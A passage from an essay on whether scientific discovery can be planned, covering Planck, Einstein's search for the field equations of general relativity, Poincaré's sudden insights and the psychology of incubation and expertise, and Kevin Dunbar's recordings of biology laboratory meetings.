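Planck's notes have not survived, so historians have had to reconstruct his views from his publications, as *In Europe* (2020) explains. Many have still moved towards Kuhn's conclusion, though not necessarily for his reasons. *Between classical and quantum* calls Planck "at best agnostic" about the energy of his resonators. *Planck's radiation law, the light quantum, and the prehistory of indistinguishability* (Passon and Grebe-Ellis, 2017) quotes the historian Stephen Brush's sarcastic remark that Kuhn's reading is now accepted by those historians "who have read Planck's 1900 papers".

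The remaining disagreement matters less for the question of planning, because even Klein accepted that Planck was not fully aware of how revolutionary the step was. Planck wrote late in life that his constant meant a much more radical break than he had first suspected. He was looking for a universal formula, and found it, but he was not looking for a new physics. He also did not achieve his original aim. In about 1914 he gave up his belief that the law of entropy has no exceptions and accepted Boltzmann's statistical view.

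Kuhn wrote a great deal about Planck's work, but it fits his general scheme surprisingly badly. In that scheme, a crisis comes before a revolution. Kuhn dated the start of the quantum revolution to 1906, when Einstein and Ehrenfest showed that Planck's formula required discontinuous energies. But Büttner and colleagues find little evidence of a crisis by then, and say that physicists did not widely acknowledge the need to revise the foundations of physics until the 1911 Solvay conference. Potters defends Kuhn by pointing out that he called crises the usual prelude to revolutions, not an absolute requirement. This is a fair reading, but it makes the scheme harder to test.

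The 1906 step was also less sudden than Kuhn supposed. Between 1899 and 1901 Einstein wrote about ten letters to his future wife, Mileva Marić, that discuss Planck's papers or related problems. In March 1901 he was already considering whether Planck's resonators could explain how solids absorb heat, the subject of his 1907 quantum theory. The letters suggest that some of what Kuhn called inscrutable seemed so only because he did not have them.

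Lakatos's account explains the first five years better than it explains December 1900. Planck chose a model, tried to prove that it behaved irreversibly and then used it to find the spectrum, and his programme largely dictated that order. By December 1900 the programme gave him no further guidance, and he turned to a method from a rival programme.

### What Einstein required of a theory of gravity

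Einstein's work on gravity was much more deliberate, and some people now propose testing AI by having it repeat that work. His special theory of relativity, published in 1905, implied that no influence could travel faster than light. But in Newton's theory gravity acts instantly at any distance, so physicists needed a new theory of gravity even though Newton's agreed with almost every observation.

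In 1907 Einstein adopted what he later called the equivalence principle. A person in a closed box cannot tell whether it is resting on the Earth or accelerating through empty space, because objects fall to the floor the same way in both cases. He took this to mean that a theory of gravity could also extend relativity to accelerated motion. By 1912 he had concluded that the gravitational field should take the form of a metric tensor, a set of ten quantities at each point that determine distances and times. He still needed the field equations, which would specify how matter determines the metric.

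He knew a good deal about what these equations had to do. They had to give Newton's results when gravity was weak and unchanging, and they had to conserve energy and momentum. The energy of gravity itself also had to act as a source of gravity. Einstein wanted the equations to be generally covariant, meaning that they would keep the same form whatever coordinates a physicist used to label points in space and time, because he believed this would put all states of motion on an equal footing. In a letter to his friend Conrad Habicht in December 1907, he also hoped that the new theory would account for a small unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit.

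Historians distinguish two strategies in Einstein's search. In the physical strategy, he started with equations that resembled those for electricity and satisfied the requirements about Newton and energy, then checked how many coordinate systems they allowed. In the mathematical strategy, he started with expressions from the geometry of curved spaces that were already covariant, then checked whether they made physical sense. Both are forms of the generate-and-test search that Newell and Simon described, but each starts from different requirements and uses the rest as tests.

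### The equations in the Zurich notebook

When Einstein moved to Zurich in the summer of 1912, his former classmate Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, helped him with the geometry. Janssen and Renn (2015), in *Arch and scaffold*, reproduce a page from Einstein's research notebook of that winter, on which he split an expression suggested by Grossmann in two and labelled one part the "probable gravitation tensor". He rejected it at the time, but used it in the field equations he published on 4 November 1915. Elsewhere in the notebook, as *The Challenge of Editing Einstein's Scientific Manuscripts* reports, he examined the final equations in an approximate form for weak fields and rejected them too.

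Historians long thought Einstein had made an elementary mistake. To compare covariant equations with Newton's, a physicist has to choose suitable coordinates by imposing an extra condition, and Einstein's biographer Abraham Pais believed he did not yet understand this. The historian John Norton, who made the first detailed study of the notebook in 1984, found that Einstein had imposed the same condition he used three years later. Norton suggested that the problem was rotation. On a spinning roundabout, people feel a force pushing them outwards, and Einstein wanted to treat this as a kind of gravity. The equations therefore had to work in rotating coordinates, but these violate the condition.

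This would not trouble a modern physicist, who would impose the condition for one calculation and then drop it. Janssen and Renn explain that Einstein treated it as a permanent part of the theory. His equations satisfied the requirement about rotation until he added the condition. He had the right equations and a reasonable test, but he applied the test to a restricted version of them. The reconstruction is convincing but partly conjectural, because the notebook gives equations without explanations, and *Was Einstein a Lone Genius?* (2023) warns that working out his methods requires educated guesses.

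Einstein turned to the physical strategy and designed equations to conserve energy and agree with Newton. He and Grossmann published them in June 1913, in what is now called the *Entwurf* ("outline") theory. Einstein regretted that the equations were not generally covariant until August, when he found an argument that seemed to show that no acceptable equations could be. The theory also failed to explain Mercury's orbit. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso calculated a shift of 18 arcseconds a century, less than half of what astronomers had found. As Lakatos would have expected, Einstein kept the theory anyway.

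### November 1915

Einstein lost confidence in the *Entwurf* theory two years later because of requirements he had set himself. In September 1915 he checked again whether its equations allowed rotating coordinates, as he had convinced himself they did, and found that they did not. In October he discovered a mistake in an argument that had seemed to show that they were the only possible equations.

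In the *Entwurf* theory, Einstein had defined the gravitational field with a single term, by analogy with the electric field. He later called this definition a "fateful prejudice". The geometry suggested a sum of three similar terms. When he substituted this sum and left the rest of his mathematical framework unchanged, he recovered the equations he had abandoned in Zurich.

Einstein then presented four papers to the Prussian Academy in Berlin on consecutive Thursdays. The first, on 4 November, contained the recovered equations, which were not yet fully covariant. A week later he made them fully covariant by assuming that all matter was electromagnetic in origin. On 25 November he dropped this assumption and added one more term, giving the equations their final form. He may have rushed because the mathematician David Hilbert, who had heard him lecture on the *Entwurf* theory that summer,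 was working on the same problem.

The third paper, on 18 November, dealt with Mercury. The planet's orbit is an ellipse whose closest point to the sun moves slowly round. Other planets cause most of this movement, but they leave 43 arcseconds a century unexplained, about the width of a coin seen from a hundred metres. In general relativity the extra shift in each orbit, in radians, is

6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)],

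where G is Newton's gravitational constant, M the sun's mass, c the speed of light, a half the length of the ellipse and e a measure of how elongated it is. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds. The planet completes 415 orbits in a century, and 415 × 0.1035 is 43. Einstein had no quantity that he could adjust to get this answer. The extra term he added a week later did not affect it.

Einstein later insisted that he could have found the equations only through the mathematical principle of covariance. Janssen and Renn think this is highly misleading. They argue, as they did in *Untying the Knot* (2004), that he returned to the equations mainly through physics, by changing the definition of the field. They suggest that he remembered otherwise partly because he was by then using a purely mathematical approach to look for a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism. Norton gives more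 weight to the mathematics. Janssen and Renn concede that there is no conclusive evidence of which came first, and *Historical and Philosophical Insights about General Relativity and Space-time from Particle Physics* (2019) describes the physical route as still somewhat mysterious. But Einstein needed both, because he relied on the geometry to make the equations covariant and on the physical framework to show that they conserved energy.

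Historians also disagree about whether the detour was a waste. *Einstein's Zürich Notebook and his Journey to General Relativity* (2011) says Einstein lost almost three years through an error of judgement. Janssen and Renn compare the *Entwurf* theory to the scaffold that builders use to hold up an arch until it can support itself. Their account better explains why he finished so fast once the old equations failed. But Einstein did not build the framework for this purpose and, like the method Wiles abandoned in 1991, it became useful for an unexpected result.

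### Whether anyone can aim at a new theory

Quantum theory grew out of Planck's attempt to strengthen existing physics, while general relativity came from Einstein's eight-year effort to meet requirements he had largely stated in advance. Planck's case supports Kuhn's view that people do not aim at a new framework, but Einstein's is a clear counterexample to the stronger claim that they cannot. He set out to replace Newton's theory of gravity, and his requirements were precise enough to rule out a theory he had defended for two years.

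Kuhn could reply that most of these requirements came from the old framework. Agreement with Newton and conservation of energy describe only what a new theory must preserve, and Kuhn himself had said that a new paradigm must keep much of its predecessor's ability to solve problems. The most revolutionary requirement was that all states of motion should be equivalent. General relativity does not meet it, and physicists accepted the theory for other reasons. Einstein had confused this requirement with general covariance, which means that the equations keep the same form in all coordinate systems. Janssen and Renn explain the difference with maps. The shortest route between two cities may look straight on one map and curved on another, but it is the shortest route on both. Similarly, changing coordinates changes how a motion is described without making it equivalent to every other motion.

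| Einstein's requirement | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Agree with Newton for weak, unchanging gravity | Met |
| Conserve energy and momentum | Met, but as a consequence of covariance, which he had thought it limited |
| Treat gravity and acceleration as equivalent | Met, in a form he revised until 1918 |
| Keep the same form in all coordinates | Met, after he had argued that it was impossible |
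| Put all states of motion on an equal footing | Not met |
| Explain Mercury's orbit | Met |

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Einstein foresaw the theory, and it shows that his target shifted somewhat as he approached it. But a planner only needs to tell which steps are likely to bring the result closer, and most of Einstein's requirements survived well enough to guide him. Kuhn also allowed that scientists can sometimes see the shape of a new paradigm in advance, and gave Einstein's early thinking about quantum problems as an example. When Kuhn denied that science has a goal, he meant science as a whole, which could lack one even if every scientist had a plan.

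Kuhn's view that such aims are unreliable is better supported. In 1912–13 Einstein rejected the right equations because he misunderstood how to apply the requirements that led him back to them in 1915. He later spent most of his last thirty years looking for a unified field theory, again with a stated goal and with much more experience of the mathematics, but he never found one that worked.

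## Poincaré's sudden insights and the psychology of expert intuition

Kuhn's remark that a new idea can arrive in the middle of the night matches what many scientists have said about their own work. The most famous account comes from the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who described in 1908 how he had found a new class of functions 28 years earlier. People often cite it as evidence that the decisive steps in a discovery come from the unconscious and depend little on planning. Psychologists have since tested parts of this idea by studying whether breaks help people solve problems, and why experts can often see what to do without working it out.

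### Four ideas in 1880

In *L'Invention Mathématique*, Poincaré recalls that for two weeks he tried for an hour or two a day, without success, to prove that functions of a certain kind could not exist. One evening he drank black coffee and could not sleep, and he felt ideas colliding until pairs of them locked together. By morning he had shown that some of these functions do exist. He named them Fuchsian functions, after the German mathematician Lazarus Fuchs.

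Poincaré next set out deliberately to write the functions as a ratio of two series. He asked what properties the series would need, then constructed them. He then left Caen, where he taught, for a geological excursion and forgot about mathematics. As he put his foot on the step of an omnibus at Coutances, it occurred to him that the transformations he had used to define the functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain of it, carried on with a conversation, and checked the result when he got home.

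Two more ideas came in the same way, one on a walk by the sea and one in the street during his military service. Between the two, he worked systematically through the remaining cases until one difficulty was left, and he knew that solving it would settle everything else.

| Where the idea came | What he had been working on | What the idea gave him |
|---|---|---|
| In bed, after coffee | A proof that the functions could not exist | A proof that some of them do |
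| On the omnibus step | The functions, until the trip interrupted him | A link to non-Euclidean geometry, which he had not been looking for |
| On a clifftop walk | Questions in arithmetic, without success | The same link for arithmetic, which led him to further Fuchsian functions |
| In the street | One remaining difficulty | The solution to that difficulty |

Only the last idea solved a problem Poincaré had already identified as the next one to solve. The first contradicted what he had been trying to prove.

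### The papers from 1880

Poincaré told this story 28 years later, and Benzer's mistake about his own virus research shows how unreliable such memories can be. But some of Poincaré's papers from the time survive. One, published as *Extrait d'un mémoire inédit de Henri Poincaré sur les fonctions fuchsiennes*, was his entry for a Paris Academy of Sciences prize for an important improvement to the theory of linear differential equations, so he was working on a problem that other people had chosen. He also sent the Academy three supplements, which the historians Jeremy Gray and Scott Walter published in 1997 as *Trois suppléments sur les fonctions fuchsiennes*. The first, dated 28 June 1880, already contains the link to non-Euclidean geometry, so if his memory is right, the omnibus trip took place before then.

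The supplement also shows what Poincaré used the link for. He takes an equation in a variable x and defines z as the ratio of two of its solutions. As x ranges over its whole plane, z fills a four-sided patch with curved edges. Two operations turn this patch into copies of itself, which form a sort of chequerboard inside a circle. If the copies cover the circle without overlapping, each value of z belongs to only one value of x, and x is a well-behaved function of z. But the patches have different shapes and get smaller towards the edge of the circle, so it is hard to tell whether they overlap.

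Half a century earlier, Nikolai Lobachevsky had published a geometry in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. If Poincaré measured distances inside the circle by Lobachevsky's rules, all the patches had the same size and shape, so he only had to ask whether equal tiles could cover Lobachevsky's plane. Each tile consists of two triangles whose angles are 180 degrees divided by whole numbers, and he argued that such triangles always fit together. The kind of function depends on the sum of the angles.

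| Example of a triangle's angles | Sum | What the triangles cover | Kind of function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90°, 60°, 36° | 186° | A sphere | Rational (a ratio of two polynomials) |
| 90°, 60°, 30° | 180° | An ordinary flat plane | Doubly periodic (it repeats in two directions) |
| 90°, 60°, about 25.7° | about 175.7° | Lobachevsky's plane | Fuchsian |

The idea that came to Poincaré on the omnibus therefore gave him a way to settle, in a large class of cases, whether the functions existed. The supplement is a finished argument, so it can't prove that he had been asking this question beforehand. But by his own account he had already used the transformations to define the functions, so he had one half of the connection.

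The supplement makes the work look less smooth than Poincaré later remembered. In 1908 he said he had formed his series without difficulty, but in June 1880 he wrote that one kind of series had not given the results he expected. He included it anyway because he was convinced someone would find a use for it, and he asked the judges to read one part of the calculation closely because he needed it later. A year afterwards, in a letter to Felix Klein, a German mathematician working on similar functions, he called non-Euclidean geometry "the real key to the problem". The letter confirms that the idea mattered, but historians depend on his memory for the stories of the coffee, the omnibus and the walk.

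### Unconscious selection

Poincaré thought sudden ideas came from long unconscious work. He said that inventing means choosing, because anyone can combine mathematical objects but almost all the combinations are useless. In his theory, the unconscious mind blindly forms great numbers of combinations, and only those that appeal to the mathematician's sense of beauty reach consciousness. His evidence was that sudden ideas that turned out to be false would usually have been elegant if true. He thought the beautiful combinations were also the useful ones, because a harmonious arrangement points to a mathematical law.

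This is a generate-and-test search like the one Newell and Simon described, except that the test is beauty and not progress towards a goal. Poincaré saw that even the unconscious could not form every possible combination, so he proposed that conscious work determines which ideas take part. He compared ideas to atoms hooked to a wall. In his account, deliberate effort unhooks some of them, which the mathematician chooses with a definite aim, and sets them moving. This would explain why, in his experience, inspiration came only after days of effort that seemed wasted. He also insisted on a second period of conscious work to check the result, because the feeling of certainty sometimes deceived him, especially when an idea came to him in bed.

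The mathematician Jacques Hadamard developed Poincaré's account of sudden insight in a 1945 book. He used four stages that Graham Wallas had already named: preparation, incubation (time away from the problem), illumination and verification. Preparation and verification are deliberate. Hadamard added that verification produces results from which further research can start, so the mathematician must also decide where to go next. He considered two simpler explanations of incubation, that rest refreshes the mind and that a break lets people forget a wrong approach. He preferred to explain it by unconscious work, but later experiments have given more support to forgetting.

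### Experiments on taking a break

In a typical incubation experiment, people work on a puzzle, do something else for a few minutes, and then return to it, while a control group works without a break. Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, combined 117 such studies and found an average benefit of about 0.32 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average person who takes a break does better than about 63% of those who don't.

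Taking a break from a problem helped people more with tasks that call for many different ideas, such as listing unusual uses for a brick, than with word or visual puzzles that have one answer. People who had worked on the problem longer beforehand gained more from the break, which fits Poincaré's claim about preparation. A demanding task during the break reduced the benefit. For word puzzles, doing an easy task during the break helped more than resting, so recovery from tiredness is unlikely to be the whole explanation for why breaks help.

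A more recent meta-analysis of 52 studies by Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity*, found a slightly larger average effect of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.53). Unlike Sio and Ormerod, they found that the difficulty of the task during the break made no reliable difference. The finding that breaks help a little seems fairly secure, but the reasons for it are much less certain.

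Some direct evidence suggests that breaks help people forget wrong approaches. Smith and Beda, in *Old Problems in New Contexts*, gave people misleading clues to word puzzles in one setting, then tested them again in the same setting or a new one. People solved more of the puzzles after a delay, and the delay helped more in a new setting that did not remind them of the wrong clues. Smith and Beda suggest this is why so many famous insights happened away from work. It would fit Poincaré, who had his ideas in bed, on an omnibus, on a cliff and in a street. On this view, a break can help without any unconscious work on the problem.

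Evidence for unconscious work is weaker. Some psychologists reported that people choose better between complicated options after a distraction than after thinking about them. *On making the right choice* found no such advantage in a meta-analysis and a replication with 399 people. In an influential 2012 experiment, people who did an easy task during a break then thought of more new uses for everyday objects, which suggested that breaks work by letting the mind wander. Murray, Liang and colleagues, in *What are the benefits of mind wandering to creativity?*, found no evidence for this idea in two studies with 443 people. Du, Gordon and Tolmie (2025), in *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation*, found that people listed more uses after a break, but how much their minds had wandered made no difference. However, in a preregistered study of creative writing, McDaniel, Habibi and Kaplan (2025)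 found that people whose minds wandered more during the break improved more.

These experiments differ greatly from Poincaré's experience. The participants spent minutes on puzzles that somebody else had designed, most of which needed no special knowledge. The experiments can show that a break sometimes helps, but not that months of unconscious work produce new mathematics.

### When physicists have their ideas

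In *When the Muses Strike*, Gable, Hopper and Schooler (2019) asked theoretical physicists and professional writers to report their most important creative idea each evening. The first study followed 45 physicists and 53 writers for two weeks, and the second followed 27 physicists and 60 writers for one week. The researchers counted an idea as coming during mind-wandering only if the person was doing something unrelated to work and thinking about something unrelated to the idea.

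About a fifth of the ideas met this definition (19.9% in the first study and 19.2% in the second). People rated them as creative and important as their other ideas, both that evening and three or six months later. Ideas about a problem the person was stuck on were about twice as likely to come during mind-wandering as ideas about a problem that was going steadily (26% versus 14% in the first study).

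These results partly support Poincaré's story, since ideas do come to people who have stopped thinking about a problem, particularly when they are stuck. But four in five ideas came while people were working or thinking about the problem. Among physicists, the share that came at other times must be lower than one in five, because only 18.8% of their ideas in the first study and 12.3% in the second came while they were doing something unrelated to work. People also spend much of the day not working, so an hour away from the desk probably produces fewer ideas than an hour at it.

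Participants also said whether each idea had felt like an "aha" moment. They rated the "aha" ideas as more creative and important at first, but over the following months those ratings fell more than the ratings of other ideas. This is a good reason to be careful with stories of sudden insight, since scientists may remember the exciting moments better than the useful ones. Stories can also become exaggerated when they are retold. Gable and colleagues introduce the omnibus episode as the moment when the foundation of non-Euclidean geometry came to Poincaré, but Lobachevsky had published his geometry before Poincaré was born.

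### What experts recognise

Intuition has a less mysterious explanation when an expert meets a familiar kind of problem. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions from real games to a master, a good amateur and a beginner for five seconds, then asked them to set up the pieces from memory. The master placed about sixteen pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces stood at random, the master did no better than the others. (Later work combining many experiments found that stronger players have a small advantage even then.)

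The master's memory was therefore good mainly for chess positions that made sense. Chase and Simon concluded that masters see familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, where beginners see separate pieces. Each chunk reminds the player of moves that tend to be good in such positions, which helps explain why masters can consider so few moves. A good move may seem to come from nowhere because the player recognizes the position in a fraction of a second and has no reasoning to report. Simon thought that intuition in general was recognition of this kind.

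Even in chess, experts need to look ahead as well as recognize familiar patterns. In 2012 Jerad Moxley and colleagues compared the first move that players mentioned with the move they chose after several minutes' thought. Stronger players had better first ideas, but thinking longer still improved their choices on both easy and hard problems. Recognition can also get in the way. Merim Bilalić and colleagues gave strong players a position with a well-known winning sequence and a shorter, less familiar one. Many found only the first. They said they were looking for something better, but eye tracking showed that they kept looking at the squares involved in the solution they already had. A break or a change of setting could plausibly help a player who is stuck in this way.

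### Working backward and working forward

Jill Larkin, working with Simon and others, reported a similar difference in physics in 1980. Suppose a bullet accelerates steadily from rest along a barrel half a metre long and leaves it at 400 metres a second. A student has to find how long the bullet was in the barrel.

A novice typically uses means-ends analysis, starting from the unknown time. Distance equals average speed multiplied by time, so the novice needs the average speed, and finding it becomes a subgoal. The average speed is half the sum of the first and last speeds, which are both known, so it is 200 metres a second. The time is then 0.5 metres ÷ 200 metres a second, or 0.0025 seconds. An expert sees steady acceleration with known first and last speeds, works out the average at once, and then gets the time. The expert uses the same two equations but doesn't need to set a subgoal,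 because they recognise from the situation what to calculate at each step.

In this sort of problem, the people who know least do the most explicit planning. But the problems were routine for the experts, who could be confident of reaching the answer by calculating whatever they could. The early comparisons also involved very few people. In 1992 Anthony Priest and Roger Lindsay tested larger groups and found that novices, like experts, worked mainly forward. The experts differed from the novices more in their ability to plan a whole solution in advance. An expert who works forward may therefore have no need to plan, or may have planned quickly and silently before writing anything down.

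### Removing the goal

The educational psychologist John Sweller found that a specific goal can make learning harder. In experiments in the early 1980s, he and his colleagues gave some students ordinary problems with one unknown to find, and told others to calculate as many quantities as they could. The second group learned sooner to work forward from the given information and did better on later problems.

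Sweller's explanation is that means-ends analysis takes up a lot of attention, because the student has to keep the goal and any unfinished subgoals in mind. The method may get the answer efficiently, but it leaves little attention for noticing which situations call for which step. Without a goal, the student only has to look at the problem as it stands and see what follows from it.

The effect also appears when people have to discover how something works. Regina Vollmeyer and colleagues had people control a simulated water tank and work out how its inputs affected several measurements. People without a specific target learned more about the system. They could reach the original target about as well as those who had aimed at it all along, and did better when the experimenters set a new one.

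This is the best experimental evidence here against planning at every step. Someone who doesn't yet understand a subject may do better to explore it for a while than to keep asking how to reach the goal. But the students did not have to choose which subject to explore, and the tank had only a few inputs. With thousands of possible quantities, a student told to calculate as many as possible might never reach a useful one.

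### Whether insight replaces planning

Poincaré's insights all followed long, deliberate work on problems he had chosen to pursue. He had worked for two weeks before the first, and he had dealt with every case but one before the last. When he did not recognise an answer, he worked backward from what he wanted, for example by asking what properties his series would need. He also had to check each idea and decide what to do with it. Gray observes that Poincaré seldom took the theory of a group (the kind of structure his transformations form) further than the problem at hand required. Wiles's 1994 insight also came during deliberate work on a problem he had pursued for eight years.

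Still, Poincaré did not plan the most important step. He did not turn to non-Euclidean geometry on the omnibus hoping it would help with his functions. If his own theory is right, the idea reached his consciousness because it was beautiful. His earlier work helped make the idea possible, but so did the coffee he drank, and drinking it was not part of a plan to find Fuchsian functions. If historians count everything that came before an insight as preparation for it, they can make any discovery look planned.

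This objection is right about the omnibus, and it shows that scientists need not foresee each step. But it does not show that Poincaré could have done without a goal. Plenty of mathematicians knew some non-Euclidean geometry in 1880, but the connection was useful only to someone who was trying to understand these functions. The connection also did not have to come in a flash. In his letter of June 1881, Poincaré acknowledged that Klein had noticed some of the results before him, and said this did not surprise him because Klein knew non-Euclidean geometry so well.

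## Biologists observed at work in their laboratories

Historians cannot recover much of the thinking behind Poincaré's discovery from his memories and finished papers. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar tried to avoid this problem by recording scientists while they were still working on a problem of their own. According to The Transmitter's *In memoriam*, he spent a year's sabbatical at Stanford University in the early 1990s observing how other scientists think.

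### A year of laboratory meetings

In *How scientists think*, Dunbar explains that he chose molecular biology because its researchers were making discoveries quickly. He consulted several scientists, including a Nobel Prize winner, and identified six leading researchers at one American university. All six agreed to take part, and he selected four of their laboratories. The largest studied the immune system and had 22 postdoctoral researchers. The other three were much smaller and worked on bacteria, parasites and HIV.

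Dunbar spent the first four months getting to know the scientists and reading their grant proposals and draft papers. He found that many new ideas came up at the weekly laboratory meeting, where one researcher presented recent results and the others questioned them, so he made recordings of these meetings his main evidence. Before each meeting, he asked the presenter what the data meant and what they planned to do next. Afterwards, he asked whether the meeting had changed their mind. Transcribers with a background in molecular biology wrote out the recordings, and coders classified the statements by the kind of reasoning they contained.

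Dunbar also chose projects that had just started or were about to start, so neither he nor the scientists knew how they would end. Of the four projects he followed in the immunology laboratory, two led to discoveries, one failed and one made little progress. Neither of the two he analysed in the bacteria laboratory reached its goal, while all four in the parasite laboratory produced important results. Although Dunbar selected the laboratories for their success, he could not select projects by their outcome, so his evidence is less one-sided than a collection of famous discoveries.

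### Where the analogies came from

Dunbar counted the analogies in 16 meetings, four from each laboratory, and found 99. Only two came from outside biology. In one, a scientist dismissed a result from a DNA-copying technique by saying that a monkey will eventually type Shakespeare. Popular accounts, by contrast, often credit discoveries to a comparison with a remote subject, such as Ernest Rutherford's supposed comparison of the atom to the solar system.

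| Purpose of the analogy | Same organism | Another organism | Outside biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form a hypothesis | 3 | 20 | 0 |
| Design an experiment | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Fix an experiment | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Explain something | 23 | 20 | 2 |

Most of the analogies that led to hypotheses came from other organisms, and the biologists had a routine way of finding them. They sequenced a gene and searched a computer database for similar genes. If they knew what one of those genes did in, say, a clam, they could guess that theirs did the same in the malaria parasite. This routine produced 31 of the 57 analogies with other organisms. The routine is a good example of heuristic search, because the biologists could not know which genes they would find but had reason to expect that a similar one would be informative.

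In *Analogies Out of the Blue*, Saner and Schunn (1999) used the same method in a psychology department and found 67 analogies in five laboratory meetings and three formal talks. Researchers never reasoned with analogies to distant subjects in the laboratory meetings, but often did in the talks. The sample is small, but it suggests that scientists add many of the striking comparisons when they explain a finished idea to an audience.

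### Results that nobody predicted

Dunbar and his student Lisa Baker examined four meetings of the immunology laboratory more closely. The presenters reported results from 70 experimental conditions, such as the same cells with and without a treatment. In Dunbar's count, 22 results were expected and 18 were unexpected. The other 30 came from exploratory experiments, for which the scientists had made no prediction.

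Baker had earlier counted 27 unexpected results and only 21 exploratory or unclear ones in *How Scientists Reason* (1994). The two counts probably differ by nine because some results surprised the presenter even though Baker could not identify a hypothesis behind them. On either count, the scientists correctly predicted fewer than a third of their results.

The biologists spent much more time on surprising results than on expected ones. Baker recorded 176 interactions between the presenter and the group about unexpected results and 23 about expected ones, or roughly 6.5 for each surprise and one for each expected result. However, four to ten of the surprises received most of the attention. Ten of the surprises contradicted the presenter's hypothesis, and eight of these led to new hypotheses. Another eight fitted the hypothesis but were larger or smaller than expected, and four of these led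 to new hypotheses. With so few cases, the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant.

The exploratory experiments were also planned. Baker describes a scientist who believed that one of a class of molecules must be involved in binding, and tested several to see whether any would bind. He had no prediction for any particular molecule, but he chose the tests because he expected them to help answer a question he already had.

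Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004), in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, analysed a larger sample from Dunbar's recordings, covering 12 meetings in three laboratories. The laboratories' size and subjects suggest they were the three smaller ones. The scientists reported 417 results from 165 experiments, and 223 of the results (53%) contradicted their predictions.

The scientists first blamed the method for 196 of the 223 results, for example by suspecting that they had kept the cells at the wrong temperature. They considered a theoretical explanation for the other 27 (12%). They followed up 154 of the results with further experiments, and 84 turned out the same way again. The scientists then gave theoretical explanations for 51 of these 84 (61%) and blamed the method for 33.

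This seems to conflict with Baker's finding that the immunologists rarely tried to explain surprises away. The laboratories may have differed, or the immunologists may have repeated more of their experiments before presenting them. Also, Baker counted passages of reasoning, so a surprise discussed at length counted many times, while Fugelsang and colleagues counted each result once.

The scientists knew from experience that methods often fail, so it was reasonable to blame the method first, even if this can look stubborn. Repeating an experiment is also a small piece of planning, because a second identical result is useful mainly for deciding whether to revise the theory.

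### A discovery on tape

Dunbar calls it "distributed reasoning" when several people contribute steps to the same argument. In one meeting of the HIV laboratory, a researcher drew 11 general conclusions from five sets of findings. His colleagues narrowed three of them, broadened one, replaced two and rejected one. In that laboratory, about 30% of the inductions and deductions combined premises from more than one person.

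The immunology laboratory made one of its discoveries during a meeting that Dunbar was recording. He changed the names of the diseases and left some details vague to protect the scientists' identities, so outsiders cannot check his account against their published work.

A postdoctoral researcher was studying how B-cells, a type of immune cell, cause disease in hamsters. One kind causes disease in the heart and another in the joints. He expected each kind to travel only to its own organ, but found both kinds in both places. The director asked how this had happened, and the researcher said he did not know. The director then narrowed the question, asking what the two kinds of cell had in common that could let them into the heart. The researcher remembered a colleague's experiments and suggested a chemical change that both kinds had undergone.

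Others built on this suggestion, but their first explanation did not account for all the results. In a second round of discussion, they questioned an assumption they had all shared, that a single mechanism both brings the cells into an organ and starts the disease there. They proposed two separate mechanisms and worked out what each might be. Someone then applied the idea to a similar human disease. They all shouted with excitement when they realised how much the new model could explain.

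Nobody came to the meeting looking for this theory. The researcher had planned an ordinary experiment, and the director turned its odd result into a question the others could help answer. The group then worked out the theory in an afternoon, whereas one person might have taken months or never managed it.

A week later, and again after one, three and nine months, Dunbar asked the researcher how the discovery had happened. The researcher never recalled the analogies people had made in the meeting, or that the group had done the reasoning together. Dunbar also reports that many of the key steps in a discovery are never recorded in laboratory notebooks. Even a historian who relies on notebooks may therefore credit one person with reasoning that several people shared, and may conclude that a discovery was planned when it came out of a conversation.

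### Hypotheses, experiments and goals

Dunbar had already studied discovery in controlled experiments. In 1988 he and the psychologist David Klahr described scientific reasoning as a search through two spaces, one of possible hypotheses and one of possible experiments. A scientist can choose an experiment to test a hypothesis, or run experiments first and form a hypothesis from the results.

In one study, 20 students tried to find out what the repeat key did on a programmable toy tank. They typed in a series of moves, pressed the key and a number N, and watched what happened. The key made the tank repeat the last N steps once, but most students first guessed that it did something else. The choice of experiment mattered a great deal.

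| Hypothesis | Extra moves after "forward", repeat 1 | Extra moves after "forward, turn, fire", repeat 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the whole program N times | Forward | Forward, turn, fire, forward, turn, fire |
| Repeats the last step N times | Forward | Fire, fire |
| Repeats the last N steps once | Forward | Turn, fire |

The test with three moves distinguishes all the hypotheses, but the test with one move distinguishes none of them. Klahr and Dunbar called seven of the students "theorists", because they thought of the right rule before they had the evidence for it. The other 13, the "experimenters", ran tests without a hypothesis until they noticed the pattern. Exploring this way also worked in this task, but it took about twice as long.

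In an experiment published in 1993, Dunbar gave students a simulated genetics laboratory based on work by François Jacob and Jacques Monod, who won a Nobel Prize for discovering how genes control one another. The students first learned that some genes switch others on. They then had to explain a case in which the controlling genes switched others off, so students who looked for a gene that switched others on kept getting unexpected results.

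The website Global Cognition reports that none of the students who kept looking for support for their original hypothesis discovered the mechanism, while those who made explaining the surprise their new goal tended to find it. In a second experiment, Dunbar let students find the kind of gene they were looking for, and more of them then discovered the other mechanism. This is better evidence that holding on to the first goal had hindered students, because in the first experiment the better reasoners may just have been more willing to change their goal.

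The result resembles Sweller's finding that a specific goal can make learning harder, except that Dunbar's successful students still had a goal. They replaced one that assumed the wrong answer with one that left the answer open.

The researcher Marina Dubova describes a more recent computer simulation in the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method*. Artificial agents that used theories to choose their experiments collected a narrower range of data. They rated their theories highly and never found out how often those theories were wrong. Dubova warns against concluding that human scientists should choose experiments at random. Scientists in real laboratories also have colleagues who object, as the HIV researcher's did.

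### Krebs and the urea cycle

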